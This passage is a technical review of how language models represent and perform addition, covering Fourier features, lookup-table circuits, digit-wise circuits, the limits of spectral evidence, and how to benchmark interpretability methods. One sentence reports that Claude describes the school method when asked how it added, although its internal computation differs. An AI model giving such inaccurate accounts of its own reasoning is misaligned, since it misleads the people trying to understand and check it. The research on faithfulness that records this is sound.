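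For each arithmetic operation, researchers took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and compared the inputs that activated each neuron with a list of rules. They matched 91 percent of the neurons to at least one rule. Removing all the neurons matched to a rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

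The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. A correct answer therefore depends on the strength of each neuron's contribution as well as on having a suitable rule.

Nikankin and colleagues consider the Fourier account incomplete, but it overlaps with their description in terms of narrow rules, much as the matrix and coset descriptions of permutation networks overlap. A rule about even numbers is a wave of period 2, and a rule about a range of results needs slow waves. The neurons of a modular addition network would also look like narrow rules if we classified them one at a time, since each responds to certain parts of a circle. They form an algorithm because their phases are related in a way that makes the unwanted terms cancel. To decide between the two accounts, researchers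 would have to check whether neurons in language models are related in a similar way.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found parallel paths for addition. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out the last digit using features that resemble entries in a lookup table. For example, one feature responds when the numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that Claude describes the usual school method when asked how it got the answer, so its own explanation would be a poor reference for testing interpretability methods.

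The two paths resemble the slow and fast waves in GPT-2-XL, but a lookup table is a different algorithm from adding angles, and a Fourier spectrum may not distinguish the two algorithms. A function that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every 10 steps, so it is a sum of a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. A table of last digits can therefore produce peaks at the same periods as a Clock.

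A third possibility is that models add digit by digit. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer trained on addition processes each digit in a parallel stream and uses different algorithms for different positions. *Close enough?* (2026) cites Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in language models, even in some that read a three-digit number as a single token.

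### Periodic features that don't do the expected work

Fu and colleagues show that a peak in the spectrum of a model's number embeddings doesn't guarantee that the model can use the information. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, but the same peaks appear in the spectrum of how often each number occurs in the training text.

They prove that a representation can contain strong waves of period T even when a linear classifier does almost no better than chance at reading a number's remainder modulo T from it. A simplified version of their construction shows how. Suppose we represent each number from 0 to 99 by its last digit. The spectrum has a peak at period 10, and the last digit is easy to read. If we then add the tens digit to it, 5, 14 and 23 all become 5. The peak stays exactly as high, because every last digit occurs with the same mix of tens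 digits, but no rule for guessing the last digit from the sum can be right for more than 19 of the 100 numbers.

The problem also occurs in trained models. Fu and colleagues trained several models with about 300 million parameters on the same text. A linear classifier that read last digits from the transformer's embeddings scored 85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It did no better than chance on the embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, although these had stronger waves at period 10. When they replaced every number in the text with a randomly drawn one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the classifier's score on the transformer also fell to chance, but the transformer's Fourier peaks remained.

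Fu and colleagues criticise several studies, including Nanda and colleagues' work, for inferring modular structure from a spectrum. The criticism matters less for the network Nanda and colleagues studied, because ablations showed that it depends on its key frequencies. It is a serious problem for a method that only searches the embedding for waves, because such a method could do well on modular addition and then wrongly report a useful number system in the LSTM.

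A model that uses circular features may not use them in the way their shape suggests. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and later converts 14 into February, even though it represents months on a circle and could find the answer by adding angles modulo 12.

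To show this, Feucht and colleagues used training to find directions that carry the sum, then transferred the activity along those directions from one question to another. When they transferred it from the August question to an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Across all month questions, the model answered with the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and it never answered with a month. The extra 100 reflects the tie shown in the table of periods above. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit for such small sums.

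The addition happens largely at layer 18, where 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer, fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86 percent. The model uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours.

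This is closer to Nanda and colleagues' network than his guess suggests. In both models, neurons form groups by frequency, and each group's outputs add up to a vector that points towards the answer. But the models multiply differently. Each MLP neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the results. In about 17 of the 28 neurons in the calendar tasks, each sum uses a different input, so the neuron can form a product directly, which a ReLU neuron cannot.

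When Feucht and colleagues adjusted the waves directly, they had to make them ten times their normal size to change the model's answers, so other features probably contribute. They studied only one model and did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

*Close enough?* also cites work by Štefánik and colleagues, who found that language models from different families share wave-like number representations. How closely a model's output follows the expected waves predicts how accurate its arithmetic is. As of 2026, there is good evidence that language models use periodic features when they add, but researchers have not agreed on a full algorithm, and different models or kinds of question may need different explanations.

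### Failing and passing a simple test

A method's failure on a small, thoroughly checked circuit is more informative than its success, because researchers can find out why it failed, and the reason may apply elsewhere. For example, PCA tends to mix frequencies of similar strength, and it would have the same problem with any two features of similar strength in a language model. But a failure counts against a method only if the small network has the properties the method was designed for, which is doubtful for sparse autoencoders.

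A method that passes a test on Fourier networks may rely on something that language models don't offer, such as a complete list of inputs or neurons with a single role. This is part of what worried Casper about easy problems. Passing can also be weaker evidence than failing. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that 20 of 100 methods work on language models, and that 18 of these 20 pass the test, along with 40 of the other 80. A method that fails then has about a 5 percent chance of working on language models (2 of 42), while one that passes has a 31 percent chance (18 of 58). In this example, the test is good at ruling methods out, but most methods that pass it still don't work on language models.

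### Methods tried on both kinds of model

No published study seems to have ranked several interpretability methods on trained Fourier networks and then checked whether the ranking holds on language models. The closest evidence concerns single methods. The Local Interaction Basis had an advantage in removing unused directions from modular addition networks, but when Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to language models, it did not substantially improve on PCA. This counts against the premise that good results on Fourier networks predict usefulness on language models, but it is only one method, and its results on modular addition were mixed.

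Mueller and colleagues found a mismatch between scores on GPT-2 and on a small known circuit, but it involved a sentence-completion task, so it is weak evidence about Fourier networks. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method behind the Claude study to a mechanism that researchers already understood. Replications like this can reveal faults in a method, but comparing methods requires running several of them on the same models.

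Addition in Llama 3.1 8B may now allow a direct comparison. Researchers could run several methods on small Fourier networks and on layer 18 of Llama, and check how well each recovers the frequency planes in both. Fu and colleagues' LSTM would be a useful negative example, since it has strong waves that a linear classifier can't use. The reference for Llama would be less complete than for a small network, because Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods. Addition is the language model task most likely to resemble the benchmark, so if the methods ranked differently even on Llama's addition, the benchmark's rankings would be a poor guide to tasks that don't involve numbers.
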